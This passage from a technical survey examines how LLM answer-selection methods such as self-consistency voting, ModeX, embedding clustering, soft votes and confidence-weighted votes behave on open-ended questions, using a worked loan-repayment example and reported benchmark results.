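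| recommend the same plan for the same reason | 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 | Invest and repay nothing early |

The same samples would produce advice to clear the loan under one rule and to leave it alone under another. Semantic entropy also changes, from zero for the single cluster to about 2.2 bits for the five clusters.

Investing wins under the strictest rule even though seven of the ten answers recommend repaying something. The three answers for investing all give the same reason, while the four for full repayment give two different reasons, with two answers each. The rule therefore splits a plan's votes when there is more than one good argument for it. By contrast, the original method ignores the reasoning on math problems and counts all solutions that reach the same answer together.

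Grouping answers only by whether they recommend any repayment avoids this but leaves a lot undecided, including the amount. A1 and A10 are both in the winning cluster of seven, although the loan repayment is £12,000 in A1 and only £6,000 in A10.

The question was "Repay or invest?", which is a good reason to group the answers by plan. Any grouping rule is safer if chosen before reading the samples, because someone who has read them could choose a rule that favors a particular answer.

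### ModeX and the graph of shared words

Once a cluster has won, the user still needs a single text to read. Lamb and colleagues treat any member of the cluster as a valid final answer, which is reasonable for a one-word answer like "Shylock" but less so for several paragraphs of advice. In *ModeX*, Choi and Li (2026) propose a method that finds a group of answers and picks its most typical member without a second model.

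ModeX measures similarity by shared words. For each pair of samples, it divides the number of distinct words that appear in both by the number that appear in either. It does the same for sequences of two and three consecutive words and adds up the three results, so the score ranges from 0 to 3. "Repay the loan in full" scores 1.98 against "do not repay the loan in full", which contains all the same words in the same order, but 0 against "clear your entire debt", which shares none of them. Longer texts usually give the method more words to compare than these short phrases do, but Choi and Li acknowledge that it may miss valid paraphrases.

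The scores form a graph in which each sample is a point and each score is the strength of a link. To find the weakest place to cut the graph, ModeX gives every sample $i$ a number $x_i$ and chooses the numbers that minimize

$$\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the similarity of samples $i$ and $j$. The numbers must add up to zero and their squares to one, so the method can't simply give every sample the same number. Strongly linked samples receive similar numbers. ModeX then puts the samples with negative numbers in one group, $V_1$, and the rest in another, $V_2$.

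It tests this split by its conductance:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{total strength of the links between } V_1 \text{ and } V_2}{\min(\text{vol}(V_1), \text{vol}(V_2))}$$

Here $\text{vol}(V)$ is the total strength of each sample's links, summed over all samples in a group. If $\phi$ is below 0.8, ModeX accepts the split, keeps the larger group and tries to split it again. When no acceptable split remains, it returns the group's medoid, the sample with the highest total similarity to the others.

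ModeX's conductance threshold is lenient. If ten answers were all equally similar, splitting them into two groups of five would give a conductance of 5/9, or about 0.56. ModeX would accept this split even though the answers form no real groups.

Repeated splitting can also eliminate the most common plan. Suppose that loan answers with the same plan have a similarity of 1, that partial repayment and investing have a similarity of 0.5, and that full repayment has a similarity of only 0.2 with either. ModeX first separates the four answers for full repayment from the other six, because the similarity between those two groups is lowest. It keeps the six because they are the larger group, then divides them into three and three. It therefore returns partial repayment or investing, with three votes each, although full repayment had four. With more than two groups, ModeX does not always return a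 member of the largest, although Choi and Li present it as a generalization of majority voting.

ModeX was tested on 300 news articles to summarize, 164 programming problems and 300 competition math problems. The table compares the average score of a single sample with the average score when ModeX chooses one of 16 samples. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a reference summary, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent.

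| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, single | Qwen2.5-7B, ModeX | Llama, single | Llama, ModeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 20.17 | 21.06 | 21.30 | 22.70 |
| Code (problems solved) | 69.89% | 75.61% | 18.29% | 32.32% |
| Math (accuracy) | 70.98% | 78.00% | 38.75% | 49.33% |

(The Llama model is Llama-3.1-8B, except on code, where it is CodeLlama-7B. The paper's text credits ModeX with 78.66% on code for Qwen, but its table gives that figure for ModeX-Lite, a variant that discards samples before they are complete.)

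The math gain for Qwen amounts to about 21 problems, but it is unclear whether agreement between samples produced it. One baseline picks the sample with the lowest perplexity, which means the one whose words the model gave the highest probability on average. This baseline doesn't measure agreement, yet for Qwen the paper reports the same math score and the same four summary scores for it as for ModeX. Five identical figures are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the table may contain a copying error. For Llama, the scores differ but are still close. The baseline scores 48.00% on math and ModeX scores 49.33%, while the baseline is slightly ahead on code.

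The summary scores are also hard to interpret. ModeX favors texts that share words with the other samples, and ROUGE gives higher scores to texts that share words with a reference. When a reward model (a separate model trained to score quality) selected Qwen's summaries, their ROUGE-L was only 20.49. Either the reward model chose worse summaries than ModeX did, or ROUGE gave better summaries lower scores.

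### Embedding-Based Agreement

*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* proposes Embedding-Based Agreement, which compares samples by their embeddings instead of by the words they share. The method converts each sample into an embedding and groups the embeddings by agglomerative clustering. It then returns the sample whose embedding is closest to the average of the largest cluster.

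To decide how many clusters there should be, the method calculates a silhouette score for each possible grouping. For a single sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The sample's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

An answer's silhouette score approaches 1 when the answer is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. The method chooses the grouping with the highest average score. This avoids a fixed threshold, but the score needs at least two clusters, so it cannot identify a set of answers that all agree.

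The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and a separate model produced the embeddings. For each problem, the researchers generated 512 samples, drew smaller sets from them, and averaged the results over 50 draws. In the table, EBA stands for Embedding-Based Agreement, and the summary scores are ROUGE-1.

| Task and model | Random sample | USC, 8 samples | EBA, 8 samples | EBA, 256 samples |
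|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Llama | 52.8% | 59.7% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| Math, Qwen | 84.5% | 88.3% | 87.8% | 89.9% |
| Code, Llama | 66.0% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| Code, Qwen | 83.5% | 84.2% | 86.2% | 88.1% |
| Summaries, Llama | 29.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 30.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen | 27.8 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

The paper reports gains over a random sample of up to 17 points in math, 4 in code and about 1 in summaries. The math gain reaches 16.4 points only when software first extracts the final answers and the method clusters those. When the method clusters whole responses, as it would have to for advice, the largest math gain in the tables is 12.4 points, for Llama with a different embedding model.

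With eight samples, Embedding-Based Agreement and USC are about equally good at math, and each is better at code with one of the two models. The advantage of clustering appears with more samples. On code, Llama's score with USC fell from 70.0% with 8 samples to 67.5% with 128, while its score with Embedding-Based Agreement rose from 68.7% to 70.1%. This advantage may not matter much in practice, because someone who wants a second opinion on a loan is more likely to draw ten samples than a hundred.

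Clustering by embedding can separate responses that agree. On the math problems, with 16 samples from Llama, an ordinary vote on the final answers scored 67.3%, clustering embeddings of those answers scored 66.4%, and clustering embeddings of whole responses scored 61.9%. Embeddings of whole responses also reflect wording and reasoning, so correct solutions can end up in different clusters. Advice would have the same problem, because the recommendation may be one sentence among several paragraphs.

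The choice of embedding also matters. When Choi and Li replaced shared words with embeddings in ModeX, Qwen's math score was between 70.7% and 71.3%, no better than a single sample, though summary scores held up better. The two studies used different embedding models, so their results do not directly conflict, but they make it hard to recommend embeddings in general.

None of these tasks involves open-ended advice. A math problem has a right answer, a program passes or fails its tests, and a reader can check a summary against the article. The medical questions are closer, since many are about what to do for a patient, but each has a known correct answer. The results show that similarity can help find a correct solution or a typical summary, but not that it would help find good advice. The gains were smallest on the summaries, the only ordinary prose among the selection tests.

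### A vote without clusters

One can also skip the clusters and add up similarities directly. With $s(i,j)$ for the similarity of samples $i$ and $j$, the soft vote returns

$$\hat{i} = \arg\max_i \sum_{j=1}^{N} s(i,j)$$

This is the medoid of the whole set. If $s(i,j)$ is 1 for answers that count as the same and 0 otherwise, the sum is the number of votes for the answer, and the soft vote becomes the ordinary one. If $s(i,j)$ can also take values between 0 and 1, a similar answer contributes part of a vote.

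The soft vote is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a technique that researchers developed for speech recognition and machine translation. It chooses the output with the lowest expected loss, where $L(i,j)$ measures how bad it would be to return answer $i$ if $j$ were the right one. Nobody knows the right answer, so the other samples stand in for it:

$$\hat{i} = \arg\min_i \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} L(i,j)$$

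If the loss is $1 - s(i,j)$, the two formulas choose the same sample. The second makes it easier to see that both use the model's own distribution of answers as a guide to what is right. An error that most samples share therefore appears to carry the least risk.

Several methods use this idea. ModeX applies the soft vote within its final group. Semantic Voting, which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds up similarities between embeddings to select training outputs for a model when there are no known answers. Latent Self-Consistency, which Oh and Lee tested against USC, uses a few specially trained tokens to get embeddings from the answering model itself, then uses those embeddings to find the response that agrees best with the rest.

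*Agreement in Representation Space* tests whether the clusters are needed by comparing the full method with a version that returns the sample closest to the center of all the embeddings. If every embedding has a length of one, this version is the same as the soft vote, because the sample closest to the average also has the highest total similarity to the others. With 256 samples from Llama, both versions scored 63.9% on math. For Qwen, the full method scored 89.9%, while the version without clusters scored 85.3%, less than a point above a random sample. The paper nevertheless describes the results as nearly equivalent for both models.

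There is also a theoretical reason for clustering first. Choi and Li argue that it prevents the selection of an "average" answer that lies between two common kinds of answer and is itself rare. In the loan question, suppose that A8 and A9, like A10, would repay half the loan, and that the similarity of two answers is 1 minus the difference between the shares of the loan they would repay. Full repayment and investing, which repays none of the loan early, then have a similarity of 0, and half repayment has a similarity of 0.5 with either. Each answer in favor of repaying half has the highest total similarity, 6.5, compared with 5.5 for full repayment and 4.5 for investing.

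The soft vote therefore selects repaying half, which only three of the ten samples proposed, while a count by plan selects repaying in full. Repaying half could be a sensible compromise for someone unsure about future returns. It wins here because it lies between the other two plans, and it would still win with only two samples if the other eight split evenly between repaying in full and investing.

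## An experiment on open-ended questions: samples that barely differ

A vote can improve on a single sample only if the samples differ, however well a sameness rule groups them. In *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tried voting on open-ended questions and found that nearly all of a small model's samples usually fell into one cluster. They conclude that a vote on such questions has few different answers to choose from.

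### Three kinds of prompt

The experiment used 250 prompts. Of these, 120 are open-ended prompts from Dolly-15k, a public set of instructions that includes brainstorming, creative writing and general questions. Another 80, nearly all from TruthfulQA, have known answers written in prose. The remaining 50 are competition math problems, which serve as a control because voting should work on them.

Three small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters each answered the prompts. They were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. All three had been through instruction tuning, further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests. Each model wrote 64 samples per prompt at a temperature of 1, and the researchers compared selection methods on the first 1, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 of them. They repeated the run with new random draws. GPT-4o mini rated the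 prose from 1 to 10 as the LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers.

The voting method resembles Embedding-Based Agreement but uses a different rule for when to stop merging clusters. It lists the distances at which successive merges occur and stops at the largest jump between consecutive distances. On math problems, it groups the extracted final answers instead of whole responses and returns the most common answer in the largest cluster.

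The largest-cluster share measures how concentrated the samples are. It is the number of samples in the largest cluster divided by $N$, so 62 samples out of 64 give a share of 0.97.

### Large gains in math and small ones in prose

The table gives averages over the two runs. The baseline is the first sample, and each voting score is the best across the six sample sizes.

| Model | Math, single | Math, vote | Open-ended, single | Open-ended, vote | Known answer in prose, single | Known answer in prose, vote |
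|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 74% | 7.62 | 7.91 | 6.36 | 6.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 52% | 7.83 | 8.12 | 5.79 | 5.92 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 29% | 7.92 | 8.10 | 6.21 | 6.54 |

Voting raised math accuracy by 10 to 29 points, but the open-ended score by at most 0.30. Even these figures overstate the gains, because each uses the best score from six sample sizes. Picking the best score favors lucky results, and that score cannot fall below the baseline because one of the six sizes is a single sample. In the first run with Qwen, the open-ended gain ranged from 0.03 to 0.24, and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero only with 64 samples. On a larger set of 200 math problems, Qwen gained 8.5 points with 32 samples, compared with 15 in the table.

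Accuracy and judge scores are in different units, but we can roughly compare the gains by how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score each one covers. In math, voting covered 37% of that distance for Qwen and 38% for Llama, compared with 12 to 13% on the open-ended prompts. For Gemma, which was the worst at math, it covered 12% in math and 9% on the open-ended prompts, so the difference nearly disappears.

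USC did better than clustering with small numbers of samples. It raised Qwen's open-ended score by 0.33 with eight samples, but the gain disappeared with 64, which fits the earlier evidence that USC works poorly on long lists.

The prose scores also depend on the judge. Its ranking of answers correlated moderately (0.60) with that of a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and more strongly (0.79) with Ahmed and Elafifi's own ratings of 100 answers. But those 100 answers covered the full range of quality. Answers by one model to one prompt probably differ less, and the judge may miss small differences between them.

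### Sixty-four answers about a horse

Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the small gains to the similarity of the samples. On the open-ended prompts, the largest cluster held a median of 97% of Qwen's samples. For example, all 64 samples for "Should I buy a horse?" open with the same framing and differ only in the factors they list. The largest cluster contains 63 of them (98%), so the researchers say a vote has nothing to choose between.

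For the person asking, though, the factors are most of the advice. Suppose one answer lists stabling costs and vet bills, and another lists the hours of daily care and the need for riding experience. Someone with plenty of money and a demanding job would learn more from the second. This difference is lost in a vote on whole answers, but counting each factor separately might recover it.

Ahmed and Elafifi acknowledge that answers with the same template but different substance have similar embeddings, as A1 and A5 might in the loan example. They therefore treat the share as an upper bound on how concentrated the content is.

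Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as one describing time as a river and another describing it as a thief. The median cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity between two answers therefore comes from the prompt they share.

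*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) reports different results for the same models, using a different rule for when two answers count as the same. It counts them as different if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A classifier trained to apply this rule agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs. In ten samples, Llama-3.2-3B gave 5.1 distinct answers on average and Gemma-2-2B gave 5.7, so the largest group of matching answers could average no more than about six of the ten. The prompts invite variety, for example by asking for a riddle or the best car to buy, so these figures do not carry over directly to the Dolly questions.

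The stopping rule makes the largest-cluster share harder to interpret because it depends on the largest jump in distance between merges. Multiplying every distance by ten would leave the clusters unchanged, so 63 widely different answers and one that is even further away can give the same share as 63 near-copies and one slightly different text. However, when Ahmed and Elafifi stopped merging at a fixed cosine similarity of 0.85, the median share was 1.00, so the embeddings do lie close together.

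Answers with similar embeddings can still differ in quality, and the experiment did not measure by how much. The judge scored only answers that some method had selected, not all 64. Ahmed and Elafifi argue that a weak selector does not explain the result, because returning the medoid of all the samples, without any clusters, changed the score by only 0.03. But both methods use the same embeddings to look for the most typical answer, so neither would find an answer that is better because it is unusual. Chen and colleagues compared USC with a perfect selector on TruthfulQA, and the same comparison here would show how much better selection could have raised the score.

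### Instruction tuning as the cause

Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the concentration to instruction tuning. The median largest-cluster share was 0.38 for the base version of Qwen2.5-3B and 0.97 for the tuned version. They describe both figures as based on eight samples per prompt, but the median of 120 shares measured in eighths cannot be 0.97. That figure matches 62 out of 64, so the comparison probably mixes two sample sizes. On a separate set of 40 prompts, with eight samples from each model, the share was 0.75 for the base model and 1.00 for the tuned model, a much smaller difference in the same direction.

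The two models also differ in competence. On those 40 prompts, a single answer from the base model scored 5.53 and one from the tuned model 7.75. Some of the base model's variety probably consists of bad answers. It also received the prompts without the chat format, so the judge may have marked it down for style. Voting raised the base model's score to 6.20, which is consistent with voting needing varied samples, but that is still well below the score of a single tuned answer.

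There is a mathematical reason to expect tuning to narrow a model's answers. A common form of training rewards preferred responses and penalizes the model for moving away from its base version. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the optimal result for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

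Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's probability for the response, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the base model recommends repaying and investing equally often, and repaying earns 0.1 more reward. At $\beta = 10$ the trained model recommends repaying 2.7 times as often as investing, and at $\beta = 50$ about 148 times as often. A slight preference in the training data can make the samples nearly unanimous. A vote would then remove the few dissenting answers, a loss Ahmed and Elafifi warn about.

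Dierking and colleagues tested whether training can cause this narrowing by training copies of the same models towards opposite sides of six value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The trained side came to dominate the models' answers, even on new topics and when the base model had leaned the other way. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the effect carried over to free-form answers. The experiment shows that one-sided training can cause the narrowing, though commercial models are trained for many objectives.

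Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its stages of training. Across 15 tasks, the average embedding distance between answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.11 or 0.12 in the two fully tuned versions. The drop depended heavily on the type of training. Versions that skipped instruction tuning and used only reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

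They also measured diversity among correct answers alone, to see how much of the drop came from models making fewer mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, compared with only 38% on one programming benchmark. Fewer mistakes therefore explain part of the drop, and how much depends on the task. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) even found more diversity in preference-tuned models than in base models when it counted only outputs of sufficient quality. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, on some datasets, some models vary more than the human texts or other targets they should match.

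The Olmo results also support the concern about embeddings. On prompts about contested values, samples from the reasoning version still tended to contradict one another even though their embeddings had moved close together. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence. In the version that answers directly, the contradictions declined too.

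### Larger models and advice

Ahmed and Elafifi argue that size is not the cause, but their evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on 20 prompts, where the median share was 1.00. Zhang and colleagues compared more models. In ten samples, Gemma 2 gave 5.7 distinct answers with 2 billion parameters, 3.3 with 9 billion and 3.0 with 27 billion, while Llama-3.3-70B gave 2.5. On this evidence, larger models often vary less than small ones, so using small models probably did not cause the effect.

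In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 samples from each of 25 models for 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this threshold is easier to exceed than it looks. Still, pairs of answers in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real.

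More recent models also give very similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked each model 15 questions about bird flu, repeating each question 30 times. The paper's average similarity scores, converted back to ordinary cosine similarity, lie between about 0.86 and 0.94. However, many of these questions have a factual core, where consistency is desirable.

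The closest evidence on advice comes from *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026), which compared human replies to 1,280 personal situations from Reddit with replies by GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model classified the replies and found the same supportive, reassuring approach in 46% of the human replies and in 91% to nearly 100% of the AI replies, depending on the system. In a version of Olmo 3, the share rose from 27% before instruction tuning to 74% at the end of training.

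Those percentages compare one reply per situation, but Kumar and colleagues also drew six replies per situation from the tuned Olmo model. Where the human reply had challenged the asker, at least one of the six offered a constructive challenge in only 7.9% of cases, so drawing more samples would rarely produce a different approach. This supports the idea that tuned models narrow their advice, but it concerns the stance of a reply, and two equally reassuring answers about the loan could still recommend opposite uses of the money.

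### Raising the temperature

To make the samples differ more, Ahmed and Elafifi raised Qwen's sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 on the 120 open-ended prompts. The average quality of a single sample fell by 0.81 points. Voting recovered an estimated 0.17 points, a gain that could be due to chance, which left the answers chosen by voting 0.64 points below a single sample at a temperature of 1.

Ahmed and Elafifi changed a second setting along with the temperature. At each step, the software draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability. They raised this share from 95% to 98%, which lets in more unlikely tokens and may account for some of the lost quality.

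The temperature formula shows why modest increases may do little. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026), tuning pushed the gap between the two highest logits above 14. With a gap of 14 and $T = 1$, the model picks the second token about once for every 1.2 million times it picks the first. At $T = 2$, the highest setting that commercial services allow, it does so about once for every 1,100. The researchers estimate that undoing the effect of tuning would take a temperature near 17, which would also make senseless tokens likely.

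Raising the temperature was a weak remedy in other experiments too. Jiang and colleagues raised it to 2 and added min-p, a rule that excludes tokens much less probable than the leading one, but 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.2 wrote less varied stories than a version trained for diversity at 0.8. Training for variety also has risks. When Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo to imitate human advice, the new models recovered a human range of approaches, but people ranked them above the original in only about a quarter of comparisons.

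Rewording the question takes fewer resources, but Ahmed and Elafifi did not try it. On five open-ended survey tasks, Jang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompt substantially increased the variety of answers, while superficial changes had almost no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in several ways, for instance by telling the model to avoid clichés. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. They did not establish whether rewording lowered quality, as raising the temperature had.

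## Weighting votes by confidence

A plain count gives every sample one vote. A weighted vote attaches a confidence weight $w_i$ to each sample and adds up the weights for each answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

If every weight is 1, the weighted vote is the same as the ordinary vote. When the answers to the loan question are grouped by plan, four votes are for repaying in full, three for investing and three for mixed plans (A8 to A10). If all votes for a plan have the same weight, investing overtakes repaying only when each of its votes weighs more than 4/3 as much as a vote for repaying. Weights have to differ noticeably to change the result, and they improve it only if better answers get larger weights.

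### The probability of the text

One possible weight is the probability that the model assigned to its own response. It costs almost nothing, because the software calculates token probabilities anyway while sampling. Multiplying them together penalizes length, however. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response with 20 extra tokens gets about an eighth of the weight. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried a length-normalized version in their 2022 paper. For a response of $K$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$ to the question $q$, the weight is

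$$w = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(t_k \mid q, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\right)$$

The normalized probability of an answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B scored 59.9% with raw probabilities as weights, 74.1% with normalized ones and 74.4% with a plain count. Normalized weights added nothing because they were nearly equal. If the average token probability were 0.90 in the answers for investing, it would have to be below 0.68 in those for repaying to reverse the four-to-three vote on the loan. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model's probabilities did not distinguish well between correct and incorrect solutions.

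They also tried averaging the normalized weights for each answer instead of adding them up, and accuracy fell to 22.1%. An average ignores how many samples gave an answer, so an answer that occurs once can beat one that occurs thirty times.

### Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) introduces Confidence-Informed Self-Consistency (CISC), a method that gives weights more influence on the vote. CISC first computes a confidence score $c_i$ for each response. The score can be the response's length-normalized probability, or a short prompt after the response can ask the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 or on a scale from 0 to 100. Another option, P(True), also asks for a 0 or a 1 but uses the probability of the token "1" as the score. This preserves more information, since the model would usually write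 a 1 whether that probability was 0.55 or 0.95.

CISC then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$\tilde{c}_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{c_j/T}}$$

This formula is softmax, which also turns logits into token probabilities, but here $T$ controls the vote weights and does not affect how the model samples its text. Finally, CISC adds up the weights for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. A very high $T$ makes the weights equal, which gives the ordinary vote. As $T$ approaches zero, the single most confident sample decides the result. A low $T$ can also magnify small differences in confidence. At $T = 0.01$, a score of 0.91 carries 2.7 times the weight of a score of 0.90.

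Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four benchmarks of math, general knowledge and reasoning. Weighting votes by P(True) worked best. With ten samples, it was as accurate on average as an ordinary vote with 18.6, or 46% fewer samples. At the same number of samples, however, accuracy rose by only 1.1% in relative terms, which would take a model from 70% to about 70.8%. An ordinary vote needs many more samples to make up this small difference because each extra sample adds little accuracy at that point.

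The method needs a suitable $T$, which the researchers tuned separately for each model and type of score, using a tenth of the questions and their known answers. Without the softmax step, the saving with P(True) fell from 46% to 32%.

Other studies of stated confidence also report modest gains. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 16 samples per prompt from gpt-4.1-nano on eight classification tasks. Weighting votes by the model's stated confidence beat a plain count, and a score from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. The paper calls the test illustrative and recommends checking the method on the target task first. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a model trained to state its confidence answered each trivia question 16 times. A plain vote scored 78.59%, a weighted vote 79.05%, and the most confident sample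 alone 77.75%. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the samples had it would have scored 87.19%, so weighting achieved little of the possible improvement.

### The weighting temperature and the loan

Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.5 to each answer that recommends repaying in full, 0.8 to each that recommends investing and 0.6 to each that recommends a mixed plan. The table shows each plan's share of the total weight.

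| Weighting | Repay in full | Invest | Mixed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Softmax, $T = 2$ | 0.376 | 0.328 | 0.296 |
| Softmax, $T = 1$ | 0.352 | 0.356 | 0.292 |
| Softmax, $T = 0.1$ | 0.055 | 0.832 | 0.113 |

Repaying the loan wins the vote at $T = 2$, and investing wins at $T = 1$. The result changes at $T = 0.3/\ln(4/3)$, or about 1.04. The interest rate, the savings and the ten answers are the same at every $T$, so the advice depends on a setting that is unrelated to the merits of either plan.

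The weights also depend on the scale of the scores. If the model reported the same confidences as 50, 80 and 60 out of 100 and $T$ stayed at 1, investing would get practically all the weight.

On math problems, we can prefer one temperature over another because it produces more correct answers on similar problems. Tuning $T$ the same way for advice would require questions like the one about the loan, each with a plan known to be right.

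### Self-certainty and DeepConf

One way to avoid the problem of scale is to use only the order of the scores. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, rank the samples from most to least confident and give the sample at rank $r$

$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

votes. They call this Borda voting, after an election method in which voters rank the candidates. At $p = 0$ every sample gets one vote, and a large $p$ lets the top-ranked sample decide.

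In the loan example, the answers for investing take ranks 1 to 3 and those for repaying in full take ranks 7 to 10. With $p = 0.3$, which the paper suggests for up to 16 samples, investing wins by 5.8 votes to 5.1. If $p$ is below about 0.21, repaying wins. Ranking therefore replaces one adjustable setting with another. It also ignores how far apart the confidences are, so the result would be the same if they were 0.50, 0.52 and 0.51.

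The scores that Kang and colleagues rank are a measure they call self-certainty. It uses the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have chosen at each step, not just the one it drew. For a response of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, with $p_i(j)$ as the probability of token $j$ at step $i$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{1}{V} - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log p_i(j)\right)$$

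The value is zero when all tokens are equally likely and rises as probability concentrates on a few of them. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 split gives 0 and a 90–10 split gives 0.51.

On MATH, with 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary vote scored 63.4%. Borda voting, which weights votes by self-certainty, scored 64.1% with the best value of $p$ that the researchers tried. Using self-certainty without counting votes did much worse. Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty scored 56.7%, and averaging self-certainty for each answer scored 32.9%, for the same reason that averaging failed in 2022. Kang and colleagues also report that self-certainty works on open-ended tasks, but they tested this on code generation, where a program passes or fails.

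An average over a whole response can hide a short passage where the model was unsure. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepConf, which can look for such passages. DeepConf starts from a confidence value for each token, the negative average log-probability of the few most likely candidates at that position (*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, 2026). The value is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very low log-probabilities. DeepConf can average these values over the whole response, groups of tokens or the end of the response, or it can score a response by its least confident group. It then weights the votes by these scores and can discard the lowest-scoring responses before the vote.

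Fu and colleagues report accuracy of up to 99.9% on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems, with 512 samples per question. With 128 samples, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that DeepConf-style methods only marginally changed the result of a plain vote, except when they discarded 90% of the responses. Discarding 90% leaves about 51 of 512 responses, but it would leave only one of the ten answers about the loan, which is too few for a vote.

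### Easy questions and right answers

A confidence score can be accurate but useless for weighting votes. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If its confidence is always 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.05 on the hard ones, it is perfectly calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often its answers are right. But all answers to the same question get the same weight, so the result is the same as an unweighted vote. Softmax also removes such differences between questions, because adding a constant to every score for a question doesn't change the weights.

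The researchers therefore measured how well each score distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. Across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The table's calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after rescaling, so lower is better.

| Confidence score | Calibration error | Right answer ranked higher | Size of ordinary vote that matches 10 weighted samples |
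|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Length-normalized probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated confidence score was the least useful for voting, while the within-question comparison correctly ranked all four scores by their usefulness. Four scores are a small sample, but the explanation is convincing. Even P(True) scored the wrong answer above the right one in more than a third of the pairs.

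*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, which is mainly about votes that lower accuracy, tested the same distinction with a different measure. Qwen2.5-7B answered each of the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA, 64 times. Each answer's margin was the log-probability of the chosen option letter minus that of the next most likely option. A margin above 10 means that the chosen letter was more than 22,000 times as probable as the next most likely one.

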